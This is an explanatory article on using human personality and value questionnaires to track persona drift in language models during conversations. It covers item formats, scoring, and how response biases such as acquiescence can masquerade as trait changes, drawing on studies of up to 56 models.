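# How answer format affects personality and value questionnaires used to track language models during conversations

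## Questionnaires as repeated measurements inside a conversation

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or word fragment) from all the text before it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train the models to present a fairly steady character, but users can ask for a different one, such as a strict tutor or a figure from a novel. The character a model presents, whether default or assigned, is its persona. Because each prediction depends on everything earlier in the conversation, a long exchange may change the persona, which researchers call drift.

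Researchers often look for drift with questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. They stop the conversation at chosen points, present statements from a personality or value inventory, and ask the model how well each one describes it. A single statement or question is called an item, and the one or more items presented at a given point form a questionnaire probe. The model usually answers with a Likert rating, a choice on an ordered scale such as 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

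The appeal of repeating a questionnaire during a conversation is mostly practical. A model may be explaining a recipe at turn 5 and consoling someone at turn 40, so a difference in tone between the two replies could come entirely from the task. Asking an item with the same wording at both turns keeps the task constant. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in their review *Large language model psychometrics*, describe structured tests as objective, easy to run in bulk and easy to score automatically. They also warn that models' sensitivity to prompts and context strains a basic assumption of human testing, that traits are stable. This is awkward for drift researchers, who use instruments designed on that assumption to test whether it fails.

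### Choosing a baseline for a score at turn 40

An agreeableness score of 3.8 at turn 40 means very little without a baseline. The obvious baseline is the same model's score, with the same persona instruction, before any conversation. But the difference between the two scores combines the effects of the conversation's length, its topic, the user's manner, and chance variation between runs. Separating these effects requires more baselines, such as scores from an earlier turn of the same conversation or from an equally long conversation about something else.

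In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) told models to play one of 60 characters from Tolkien's fiction or one of 50 real people, or gave them no persona. Each model then talked with a second copy of itself, which posed as a human user, about one of five topics: grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. After the conversation, the researchers administered a value questionnaire. Most conversations were 3 messages long, but one set of experiments used up to 43. For one model, they also estimated a neutral profile by giving the questionnaire with neither persona nor conversation under 50 different orders of the answer options. This let them check whether the characters' answers were moving towards the model's default, which is more informative than knowing only that they had changed.

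Kovač and colleagues mainly report two correlations. Rank-order stability measures whether members of a population keep their order on a value, for example whether Gandalf scores above Sauron on benevolence both after a chat about chess and after one about poetry. Ipsative stability measures whether one individual's values keep their order, for example whether Gandalf ranks benevolence above power after both chats. Either correlation can stay at 1 while every rating falls by a full point, because only the order matters. Both were calculated between topics at the same conversation length, so a high value at 43 messages shows that the topics agree at that length, but the profile may still have changed a lot since message 3.

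### The Big Five and its inventories

Personality psychologists commonly describe people by five broad traits, the Big Five: extraversion (being sociable and energetic), agreeableness (being kind and cooperative), conscientiousness (being orderly and persistent), neuroticism (being easily upset) and openness to experience (being curious and imaginative). The Big Five Inventory, or BFI-44, measures them with 44 short phrases that complete the stem "I see myself as someone who...". The first phrase, "is talkative", measures extraversion. Respondents rate each phrase from 1 to 5. The BFI-10 is a ten-item short version with two items for each trait.

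The IPIP-NEO is much longer, with 300 items, and is a free counterpart to the commercial Revised NEO Personality Inventory. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave both the IPIP-NEO and the BFI-44 to 18 models. One of their prompts contains the item "I value cooperation over competition", with answers from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate").

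A questionnaire's length affects which changes repeated measurements can detect. The BFI-10 has two items per trait, so a one-point change on a single item moves the trait score by half a point. The same change moves the score by 0.11 on the BFI-44's nine-item agreeableness scale, and by less than 0.02 on the IPIP-NEO, which has 60 items per trait. Longer inventories also measure narrower traits separately. A University of Oregon guide gives the example of talkativeness and assertiveness, which usually go together in people and which a broad inventory combines into extraversion. If a model became more talkative but less assertive during a conversation, its extraversion score might not change.

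### Schwartz's values and the Portrait Values Questionnaire

Traits describe how someone tends to behave, and values describe what they consider important. The most widely used theory of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who originally distinguished ten and arranged them in a circle. In order, they are self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism (pleasure), achievement (success by social standards), power (control over people and resources), security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms), tradition (respect for inherited customs), benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), which is next to self-direction on the circle.

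In the theory, neighbouring values on the circle express compatible motives, which a person can pursue in the same action, while values on opposite sides express conflicting motives. An entry in the scale archive of GESIS, a German social science institute, uses power as an example. Power sits next to achievement because dominance and success often come by the same means, and opposite universalism because seeking control over others rarely protects their welfare. Two dimensions summarize the circle. One runs from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence), and the other from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition). Hedonism falls between openness and self-enhancement. A later version of the theory divides the same circle into 19 narrower values.

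Schwartz's circle of values is useful for drift research because, unlike the Big Five, it predicts which scores should move together. If a conversation made a persona more power-seeking, achievement should also rise somewhat and universalism should fall. A rise in power alone, or an equal rise in all ten values, would fit the theory poorly and suggest that something other than values may have changed. However, the prediction comes from human data, mostly on differences between people, so researchers can't assume that changes within one model's conversation follow the same pattern.

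Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures values indirectly. Each item briefly describes a person, and the respondent rates how much that person is like them on a six-point scale. A power item from the 21-item version begins "It is important to him to be rich" and adds that he wants money and expensive things. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), who tested the newest long version on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, explain that the PVQ asks for comparisons because people may never have put their values into words but compare themselves with others all the time. The scale deliberately has two labels for dissimilarity ("not like me at all" and "not like me") and four for increasing similarity, up to "very much like me". Most people find it socially desirable to call values important, so finer distinctions are needed at that end.

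Three versions turn up in work on language models, and they differ in more than length.

| Version | Items | Sentences per portrait | Values | Average reliability for the ten values in human samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PVQ-21 | 21 | 2 | 10 | 0.57 |
| PVQ-40 | 40 | 2 | 10 | 0.64 |
| PVQ-RR | 57 | 1 | 19, or 10 when combined | 0.77 |

The reliabilities come from Schwartz (2021), *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*. They are alpha coefficients, which have a maximum of 1 and reflect how closely the items for one value agree with each other. The PVQ-21 has only two items for each value (three for universalism), and its low reliability matters when interpreting small changes. According to Schwartz and Cieciuch, earlier work with the PVQ-21 could separate only seven of the ten values and had to merge some pairs. An apparent shift from tradition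 to conformity on this questionnaire would therefore be weak evidence of a change, even in people.

The European Social Survey used the PVQ-21, under the name Human Values Scale, in its first eleven rounds and has now replaced it. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version, which has 20 mostly one-sentence items about "this person" instead of "him" or "her". In test interviews, some Ukrainian refugees asked whether they should describe themselves as they were before the war or as they were now. The team added the word "now" to the instructions. Drift studies have the same ambiguity and usually don't resolve it. A model asked "how much is this person like you?" at turn 40 could answer for the assistant in general or for the character it has been playing for the last half hour, and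 the two answers may differ even without any drift between turns.

### From ratings to a trait score

Inventories such as the BFI-44 include both forward-keyed items, where agreement means more of the trait, and reverse-keyed items, where agreement means less. For agreeableness, "is helpful and unselfish with others" is forward-keyed and "tends to find fault with others" is reverse-keyed. Before combining the ratings, the researcher flips the reverse-keyed ones. On a 1-to-5 scale, this means subtracting each from 6, so 5 becomes 1 and 2 becomes 4. The trait score is then the mean of the ratings, or their sum in some scoring guides.

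Suppose that a model rates four agreeableness items before a conversation and again at turn 40.

| Item | Keying | Before: raw | Before: recoded | Turn 40: raw | Turn 40: recoded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is helpful and unselfish with others | forward | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Is generally trusting | forward | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tends to find fault with others | reverse | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
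| Starts quarrels with others | reverse | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Mean | | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.25 | 3.75 |

Agreeableness has fallen by 0.75. A researcher who forgot to recode would report a rise of 0.25.

The PVQ has no reverse-keyed items, but the direction of its rating scale differs between versions. In the European Social Survey's version, 1 means "very much like me" and 6 means "not like me at all", the opposite of the PVQ-RR. GESIS recommends inverting every rating (7 minus the original) so that a high score means an important value. For most comparisons, researchers also subtract the respondent's average rating over all items, a step called centring. Published descriptions of scoring are not always clear. Kovač and colleagues offered their models six answers, lettered A to F, but describe coding them from 1 to 5, so either the description contains an error or two different answers received the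 same number.

### Ways of administering a probe

A researcher giving a questionnaire to a model must first choose between presenting items one at a time and presenting them in a batch. Serapio-García and colleagues presented each item in a separate prompt, so that no answer could depend on the content of another item. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, put all 57 PVQ-RR items into one prompt because they wanted to know whether the answers within one session were coherent in the way one person's would be. A batch suits that question, but it also lets the model see its earlier answers and match later ones to them, so some of the coherence may come from the format rather than the persona.

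Asking each questionnaire item in a separate query takes a lot of compute. Kovač and colleagues needed 60,000 queries for one model playing the 60 Tolkien characters (5 random seeds × 5 topics × 60 characters × 40 items), and in a long conversation every query has to include the whole transcript.

The researcher must also decide whether each probe stays in the transcript. Unlike with a person, the researcher can question a language model without affecting the rest of the conversation, by adding the item to a copy of the transcript, recording the answer and continuing from the original. Kovač and colleagues did something similar, putting all 40 items in parallel to the same finished conversation. If the probe stays in the transcript, a model that rated itself 5 at turn 20 still has that answer in its context at turn 40 and may repeat it. The questions might also reinforce a persona that the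 model was losing. Either effect would hide some of the drift, and measuring how much requires running matching conversations without the earlier probes.

Then there is the question of what counts as the answer. Before a model writes a digit, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researcher can let the model draw a digit at random according to these probabilities, with a setting called temperature that controls how much the draws vary. Rozen and colleagues ran their study at temperatures of 0, which all but removes the randomness, and 0.7. The researcher can instead take the most probable option, as Kovač and colleagues did with the letters A to F. Or the researcher can compute an average over the probabilities:

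expected rating = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5)

A model might initially give a rating of 4 a probability of 0.55 and a rating of 5 a probability of 0.45. By turn 40, it might give 3 a probability of 0.40 and 4 a probability of 0.60. The most probable answer is 4 both times, so a researcher who records only that answer sees no change, even though the expected rating has dropped from 4.45 to 3.6. When two answers are nearly tied, a tiny shift in probability can change the most probable answer by a whole point. The expected rating is therefore better for tracking small changes, when it is available. Some commercial services do not reveal the probabilities, so researchers have to approximate the expected rating by averaging many sampled answers.

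The average also has weaknesses. It covers only the permitted digits, which may share just a few per cent of the total probability if the model was most likely to begin with a sentence such as "As an AI, I don't have a personality". Kovač and colleagues dealt with this by ending the prompt with the start of an answer and an opening bracket, which makes a letter the natural continuation. When a model writes out its reasoning first, the probabilities of the final digit also depend on the reasoning it happened to produce on that run.

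### One trait in four formats

Researchers can measure a trait without asking the model for a rating. Ye and colleagues divide tests for models into structured tests, open-ended conversations and simulations in which the model acts as an agent. The table shows four ways to measure agreeableness with one BFI-44 item, "is helpful and unselfish with others". The second statement in the forced-choice pair comes from the inventory's conscientiousness items.

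| Format | What the model receives | What the researcher records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likert item | "I see myself as someone who is helpful and unselfish with others." Answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). | A number from 1 to 5 |
| Forced-choice pair | Which describes you better? (A) I am helpful and unselfish with others. (B) I persevere until the task is finished. | A or B |
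| Open question | How do you respond when someone needs your help and giving it would set back your own work? | A free-text answer, which a reader then scores from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and unselfishness |
| Behavioural situation | The model has an assignment that needs twenty web searches and a budget of exactly twenty. A second AI agent has used up its own budget and asks for five. | The number of searches that the model hands over |

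The four records differ in their units and in which changes they could show at turn 40. The model rates the Likert item on its own, so the rating can fall whatever happens to the model's other traits. The forced-choice pair only compares two traits. Picking A gives one point to agreeableness and none to conscientiousness, and the total is always one, so psychologists call the score ipsative. If the model became less helpful and less persevering to the same degree, it could keep picking A throughout the conversation.

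An open question lets the model answer in its own words, but the answer is harder to score. Ye and colleagues list three methods: counting words that indicate a trait or value, having another model score the text, and having people score it. The last two produce observer ratings. If an observer rating changes between two turns, the cause may be the answer or the rater, so the rater should score answers from both turns without knowing which turn each came from.

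The behavioural situation never mentions the model's character. Kovač and colleagues used a milder form, in which a model playing a Tolkien character has ten silver coins and a hungry beggar asks for some. The model picked an amount from lettered options, so it was still stating what the character would do. In the search example, the model really loses any searches it gives away. But one decision can have many causes. A model that keeps all twenty searches may be unhelpful, or it may be obeying the user who gave it the assignment, so a researcher who wants to measure agreeableness has to write instructions that clearly allow the model to give some away.

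## How a rating combines content and answering habits

If a model rates the statement "is helpful and unselfish with others" a 4, its persona may be fairly helpful, or the model may tend to give high numbers whatever the statement. People also have answering habits, such as acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. *Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999) reviews the evidence. Across seven studies, an average of 22% of people agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both. Across ten studies, 52% agreed with an assertion, but 42% disagreed with its opposite. Krosnick puts the average effect of acquiescence at about 10%.

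A rise in score between turn 5 and turn 40 may come from a change in the model's persona or in its answering habits. To tell which, a researcher needs an explicit assumption about how the two combine in a single rating.

### The measurement equation

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use a simple equation:

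x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the rating and m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a 1-to-5 scale). The respondent's level on the trait is θ (theta), in the same units as the ratings. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b is a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of the item's content, and it is positive if the tendency is towards the high end. The noise ε (epsilon) is anything else that affects that one answer.

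For a respondent with an agreeableness of 4 and a response bias of 0.5, the equation gives, ignoring noise, 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 for "is helpful and unselfish with others" and 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 for "tends to find fault with others". Agreeableness raises the first rating and lowers the second, while the bias raises both.

The equation also works for choices. Suppose a respondent chooses repeatedly between a safe lottery and a risky one, and the labels A and B sometimes switch between them. A respondent who likes risk will pick the risky lottery under either label, while one who favours the label B will pick B every time. Here k records which label the risky lottery has.

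Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. Let F be the mean rating of the forward-keyed items and R the mean raw rating of the reverse-keyed ones, before any recoding. Then:

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting the second line from the first eliminates b, and adding them eliminates θ. This gives an estimate of each:

estimated trait = m + (F − R)/2

estimated bias = (F + R)/2 − m

The four agreeableness items in the earlier scoring example had F = 4.5 and R = 1.5 before the conversation, so the estimated trait is 4.5 and the estimated bias is 0. At turn 40, F = 4 and R = 2.5, so the estimated trait is 3.75 and the estimated bias is 0.25. The trait estimates match the recoded means because, with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, recoding and averaging also uses half the difference between F and R. The false "rise of 0.25" that a researcher would get by forgetting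 to recode is the rise in the estimated bias.

When a scale has unequal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, some of the bias remains in the usual trait score. If a proportion p of the items is reverse-keyed, the score equals θ + (1 − 2p)b. The neuroticism scale of the IPIP-NEO has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, so a tenth of the bias remains. If a questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items, all of the bias remains. If it has both kinds, researchers can avoid this bias by averaging each kind separately and then using the formulas above.

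### A response bias that changes during a conversation

A constant bias doesn't affect the drift a study measures. Subtracting an early F from a later one leaves the change in θ plus the change in b, and the change in b is zero if the habit stayed the same. For the same reason, it doesn't matter much if the reverse-keyed statements are worded more strongly than the forward-keyed ones, because the distortion in each estimate is the same at every measurement.

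A bias that changes is a different matter. In this example, both means rise by half a point:

| | Before | Turn 40 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward-keyed mean | 3.6 | 4.1 | +0.5 |
| Reverse-keyed mean, raw | 2.4 | 2.9 | +0.5 |
| Reverse-keyed mean, recoded | 3.6 | 3.1 | −0.5 |
| Estimated trait | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Estimated bias | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

A researcher using only the forward-keyed items would report that the trait rose by 0.5, while one using only the reverse-keyed items would report that it fell by 0.5. According to the equation, the model became more inclined to give high ratings, and the persona did not change.

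Forward-keyed items alone can also miss real drift in the trait. If the trait rose by 0.5 while the bias fell by 0.5, the forward-keyed mean would stay at 3.6 and the reverse-keyed mean would drop from 2.4 to 1.4.

A model's acquiescence might change within one conversation. In people, acquiescence is partly a lasting disposition. Krosnick reports that the correlation between people's acquiescence on two occasions is about 0.75 over one month and 0.35 over four years. *Response biases*, by Wetzel, Böhnke and Brown, cites a later study that found considerable stability over eight years. But Krosnick also describes a transient, mood-like component, because people show more similar levels of acquiescence on items that are closer together. Acquiescence also increases as people get tired. Language models don't get tired, but their answers depend on everything in the context. Forty turns with a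 user who keeps asking for confirmation could plausibly make "agree" a more likely answer to any statement. Meyer and colleagues didn't test this, since they questioned models only in fresh chats or after other questionnaire items.

With many conversations, a researcher can also check whether the persona or the answering habit varies more. Meyer and colleagues show that if trait and bias vary independently across respondents, the covariance of F and R equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. A negative correlation between F and R therefore means that respondents differ more in the trait. A positive correlation, which they found across 56 language models, means that respondents differ more in the bias. If the correlation is ρ, the bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the combined variance of trait and bias. The same algebra applies to changes. If conversations that raise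 F also tend to raise R, the answering habit is varying more than the persona. This assumes that changes in the two are unrelated, which may be false if, say, a persona becomes kinder and more inclined to agree at the same time.

Adding up answers to opposite questions can also change the interpretation of a published result. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, put 3,394 English questions about legal texts to five models in several phrasings, and concluded that the models favour "no", whether or not it means disagreement. One phrasing asked whether the model agreed with an answer, such as that a clause is valid, and another asked whether it disagreed. A consistent model would say "no" to exactly one of the two each time, so its "no" answers across both phrasings would total 3,394. GPT-4o's total was 3,453, a very slight lean towards "no". The other four models'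 totals were between 2,374 and 2,712, a clear lean towards "yes". Braun reached a different conclusion by comparing "no" in the "disagree" phrasing with the second option in a neutral version of the question, although that "no" corresponds to the first option.

### Answering habits that look like a trait

Psychologists often use "response bias" to mean more than b. Wetzel and colleagues, following Delroy Paulhus, include any systematic tendency to answer on some basis other than the item's content. Some are preferences for certain answers, such as acquiescence, extreme responding (favoring the ends of the scale) and midpoint responding (favoring the middle). Socially desirable responding, choosing the answer that makes the best impression, differs because it requires understanding the item. The table shows how each habit affects the ratings of a respondent who would otherwise have no bias.

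| Habit | Forward-keyed ratings | Reverse-keyed ratings, raw | Estimate affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acquiescence | Up | Up | Bias |
| Socially desirable responding, if the trait is desirable | Up | Down | Trait |
| Extreme responding | Away from 3 | Away from 3 | Trait, away from 3 |
| Midpoint responding | Towards 3 | Towards 3 | Trait, towards 3 |
| Preference for the first option listed | Towards that option | Towards that option | Bias, if the order never varies |

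Reverse-keyed items expose acquiescence because an acquiescent respondent agrees both that it is helpful and that it finds fault with people. A respondent trying to look good agrees with the first statement and denies the second, as a truly agreeable respondent would, so adding more reverse-keyed items doesn't help to detect this bias. Suppose that F starts at 3.6 and R at 2.4, and that by turn 40 trying to look good has raised every forward-keyed rating by 0.5 and lowered every reverse-keyed rating by 0.5. F is then 4.1 and R is 1.9, so the estimated trait rises from 3.6 to 4.1 while the estimated bias stays at 0.

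Comparing several traits can suggest, but not prove, that a model is increasingly giving desirable answers. Agreeableness and conscientiousness are desirable and neuroticism is undesirable, so a growing tendency to give desirable answers should raise the first two scores and lower the third. However, a persona that had really become calmer and kinder would show much the same pattern. What counts as desirable also depends on the audience. Wetzel and colleagues cite evidence that people rate different answers as most desirable for applicants to nursing and sales jobs. In a long conversation, the user may reveal what they admire, and a model could adapt its answers to that.

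Paulhus divides socially desirable responding into deliberate impression management and unintentional self-deception, and his questionnaire has a scale for each. UBC Sauder's *Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR)*, a page about the questionnaire, gives "I am a completely rational person" as a sample item for self-deception and "Once in a while I laugh at a dirty joke" for impression management. Using a model's answers to these items to correct its trait scores would be questionable, since Wetzel and colleagues advise against such corrections even for people. High scorers on such scales also seem more agreeable and conscientious to others who know them, so the correction could remove part of the trait itself. Wetzel and colleagues report more success with prevention. In one study, rewording Big Five items more neutrally made the answers less dependent on desirability.

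Extreme and midpoint responding also change the estimated trait. If a model begins to exaggerate, placing every rating 1.5 times as far from the midpoint as before, a trait score of 3.6 becomes 3.9 and one of 2.4 becomes 2.1, while the estimated bias stays at 0. Wetzel and colleagues point out that researchers who measure only one trait can't distinguish a high level of it from a preference for extreme answers. Measuring several traits helps, because exaggeration raises the scores above the midpoint and lowers those below it. Researchers can also count how often the respondent picks 1 or 5 on a varied set of unrelated items. One group recommends 14 items per habit, which is a lot to add to each questionnaire probe.

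Order effects come from the questionnaire's layout. People who don't think hard tend to choose an option near the top of a list they read, but more often choose one near the end of a list they hear. Krosnick suggests that on rating scales, people may accept the first answer within the range they find reasonable. Whether a similar habit in a language model ends up in b depends on the design. If 1 is always the first option, a preference for the first option lowers every raw rating and looks like a negative bias. If the researcher reverses the order at random for each item, the preference adds noise that averages out. The order of the questions is harder to deal with, because an earlier item can change how the respondent understands a later one. Norbert Schwarz's review *Self-reports* attributes such effects of wording, format and context to how people understand questions, not to random error.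 The numbers on the scale can also affect people's answers. In an experiment by Schwarz and others that Krosnick describes, answers shifted when the same eleven points ran from −5 to +5 instead of from 0 to 10.

### Ratings near the ends of the scale

The equation adds the trait and the bias with no upper limit, but ratings stop at 5. A persona with an agreeableness of 5 and no bias has F = 5 and R = 1. If the bias rises to 1, the equation predicts F = 6 and R = 2. Because the actual F can only be 5, the estimated trait falls to 4.5 and the estimated bias rises only to 0.5. Half of the change in bias therefore appears as a drop in agreeableness.

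The opposite bias, −1, also gives an estimated trait of 4.5, because F drops to 4 while R stays at 1, the lowest possible rating. So when a persona starts at the top of the scale, any change in its answering habits can look like drift towards the middle. Using expected ratings instead of single answers doesn't solve this, since they have the same limits.

The most extreme case is a respondent that gives every item the same number, as five of the 56 models did. F and R are then equal, and the estimated trait is 3 whatever that number is. If a model began to do this halfway through a conversation, all its estimated traits would move to the midpoint, although its answers would no longer contain any information about the persona.

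Meyer and colleagues call their equation deliberately simple and suggest adding terms for extreme responding, midpoint responding and how hard each item is to agree with. Each added term requires more from the questionnaire. Item response models, which estimate the probability of each answer instead of adding effects to the rating, handle the limits of the scale better and can include a separate measure of extreme responding. It is less clear whether they are worth the extra effort. Wetzel and colleagues cite a simulation in which ignoring extreme responding did not make the trait estimates substantially worse, but the simulation examined differences between respondents rather than small changes within one respondent.

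### Portrait items and centring

None of these calculations is possible with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, because it has no reverse-keyed items. Some portraits in the 21-item wording that GESIS gives contain a negative, such as "tries not to draw attention", but resembling the person described still counts towards the value being measured, which is tradition in this example. Since k is always +1, the equation reduces to x = θ + b + ε. A benevolence score of 4.5 could be a true 4.5 without bias or a true 4.0 with a bias of 0.5, and there is no way to tell which from the ratings.

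Values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle can't serve as reverse-keyed items. Power and universalism conflict when someone acts on them, but a respondent can consistently call both important. In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, Borg and Bardi (2016) analysed the answers of 54,673 people in the European Social Survey. They found that 98% of the correlations between the ten values were positive, and that the lowest was −0.04.

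Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale for half of the items, a possible solution that nobody had yet tested. On the PVQ, 6 would then mean "very much like me" for some portraits and "not like me at all" for others. This should separate a preference for high numbers from the values being measured, but a preference for the words "like me" would still raise the score for every value.

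The usual remedy is centring, which subtracts the respondent's average rating over all items from the score for each value. The score is θ + b and the average rating is the average θ plus b, so centring removes b, even if b has changed since the last measurement. It also removes the average θ, which on the PVQ includes how important the respondent considers values in general. On a personality inventory with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the average raw rating would be just m + b and would not depend on the traits.

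This example uses only four values, with one item each, and ratings recoded so that 6 means "very much like me". The last two pairs of columns show two possible outcomes at turn 40.

| Value | Before: raw | Before: centred | All rise by 0.5: raw | All rise by 0.5: centred | All but power rise by 0.4: raw | All but power rise by 0.4: centred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benevolence | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 1.1 |
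| Universalism | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 0.6 |
| Security | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.1 |
| Power | 2.5 | −1.5 | 3.0 | −1.5 | 2.5 | −1.8 |
| Mean | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 |

In the first outcome, all four ratings rise by half a point and the centred scores stay the same. That is the right result if the model has only become more inclined to say "like me", but it is wrong if the persona has started to care more about everything. In the second outcome, the power rating does not change, but its centred score falls by 0.3 because the other values rose. Centred scores are therefore ipsative, like forced-choice scores, although the researcher still has the raw ratings.

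With more values, each one has less influence on the average, but a rise in one still lowers the centred scores of the others. On the PVQ-21, a one-point rise in both power items raises the overall average by 2/21, so every other value's centred score falls by about 0.1. When researchers use the circle to check whether drift is real, they look for the fall in universalism that the theory predicts when power rises. Centring produces a small fall by itself, so only a larger one would support the theory. Centring also does not correct for extreme responding, which moves the centred scores further from zero.

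Borg and Bardi quote Schwartz's argument for centring, which is that trade-offs between values influence behaviour, so researchers should measure the values' relative importance. They reply that the average rating can be informative too, because some people are guided by values more than others. In the survey data, people with higher average ratings more often reported a sense of direction in life (a correlation of 0.22) and felt positive about themselves (0.24). Centring cut the correlation between self-direction and a sense of direction from 0.23 to 0.11. But these results don't fully rule out answering habits. Respondents reported how positive they felt about themselves by agreeing or disagreeing with a statement, so acquiescence could raise both that answer and their average value rating. The average correlated more weakly with how often they met friends (0.09) or went to religious services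 (0.07).

In a drift study, it is safest to report the raw scores, the centred scores and the average rating at each turn. If the average stays constant while the centred score for power rises, the relative priority of the values has changed, and a uniform response bias can't explain the change. If only the average rises, the PVQ can't show whether the persona's values became stronger or the model became more inclined to answer "like me".

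## Experiments with reversed statements

Separating trait from response bias matters only if language models have strong answering habits. Early evidence suggested that they might not. Serapio-García and colleagues had each of their 18 models complete the inventories 1,250 times, once for each combination of 50 short self-descriptions ("I like to remodel homes"), five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the scale. Reliability coefficients for the IPIP-NEO averaged in the mid to high 0.90s in two instruction-tuned versions of Google's Flan-PaLM with 62 billion parameters. PaLM 62B, which is not instruction-tuned, had alphas between −0.55 and 0.67. The IPIP-NEO and the BFI-44 also gave similar results in the best models, with an average correlation of 0.90 between matching traits for both Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o.

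### What a high alpha can hide

Alpha depends only on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between them after recoding, r:

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

A high alpha therefore means that the items rise and fall together across respondents, whatever the cause. If all the items are forward-keyed, a habit of giving high ratings makes them rise together just as a trait would. This table shows the alpha of a ten-item scale on which items with the same keying always correlate at 0.6.

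| What varies between respondents | Ten forward-keyed items | Five forward-keyed, five reverse-keyed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the trait | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Trait and bias equally | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Only the bias | 0.94 | −1.67 |

A negative alpha makes no sense as a reliability. It appears when, after recoding, the two kinds of item move in opposite directions.

The IPIP-NEO has nearly equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so bias alone could not have produced Flan-PaLM's high alphas. Something resembling a trait must have varied with the prompts. But alpha also rises with the number of items. With 60 items per trait instead of ten, the middle row of the table would give an alpha of 0.96 on the balanced scale, even though half of the systematic variation would be bias.

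An apparent trait may also be a varying tendency to give desirable answers. If so, scores on all the desirable traits should rise together. Serapio-García and colleagues checked whether each trait correlated more strongly with its namesake in the other inventory than with the other four traits, and required the correlations to differ by at least 0.40 on average. Flan-PaLM 540B (0.51) and GPT-4o (0.48) passed, while GPT-4o mini (0.38) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.28) did not.

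### 56 models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues compared forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items by giving the IPIP-NEO to 56 models without any persona. They presented each item in a new chat, with the same wording that people see. Forty-six of the models had public weights and 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI, tested in April 2026. The human answers came from an existing dataset of 20,993 people. For each trait, the researchers correlated respondents' average forward-keyed rating with their average raw reverse-keyed rating.

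| Trait | 56 models | Without five models that always gave the same number | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

People who agree more with statements such as "I worry about things" agree less with statements such as "I keep my cool". Models that agree more with the first kind also tend to agree more with the second. Under the measurement equation, these correlations mean that response bias accounts for 81–90% of the differences between models and 9–16% of the differences between people.

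These percentages describe differences between respondents, so they do not mean that 85% of any particular rating is bias. If every developer trained its models to be equally agreeable, that agreeableness would add nothing to the differences between models, and even a small bias could account for most of the remaining differences. The high percentages may therefore partly reflect how similar the models' traits are.

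But the models' bias is also larger than people's in absolute terms. Meyer and colleagues averaged the size of the bias, ignoring direction, over 14 personality and risk-taking measures that have both kinds of item. The average was 0.48 for the models with public weights, 0.23 for the proprietary ones and 0.09 for the average of the human answers. Averaging the human answers first cancels out many individual differences, which makes people look less biased. On the IPIP-NEO alone, the proprietary models had about as much bias as the median person for agreeableness and conscientiousness, but roughly twice as much for openness and extraversion.

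Larger models were only slightly less biased. Among models with public weights, the correlation between size and bias ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across the five traits, and none was statistically significant. It is hard to estimate how quickly the bias is shrinking from only ten proprietary models, and their developers have since released newer ones.

### Consistency across 29 instruments

The researchers added 24 measures of risk-taking, including questionnaires and choices between lotteries, which 1,507 people had also completed. With the five IPIP-NEO scales, this gave them 29 instruments that ranged from entirely forward-keyed to evenly balanced. The models looked less consistent on instruments with a higher proportion of reverse-keyed items, and this proportion had a correlation of −0.95 with the average correlation between items.

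On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the items correlated at 0.61 on average and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero, and alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one of the choice tasks. People were more consistent than the models on balanced instruments but less consistent on those with few or no reverse-keyed items. The human correlation across instruments was −0.41, perhaps because reverse-keyed items also measure the trait slightly less well in people.

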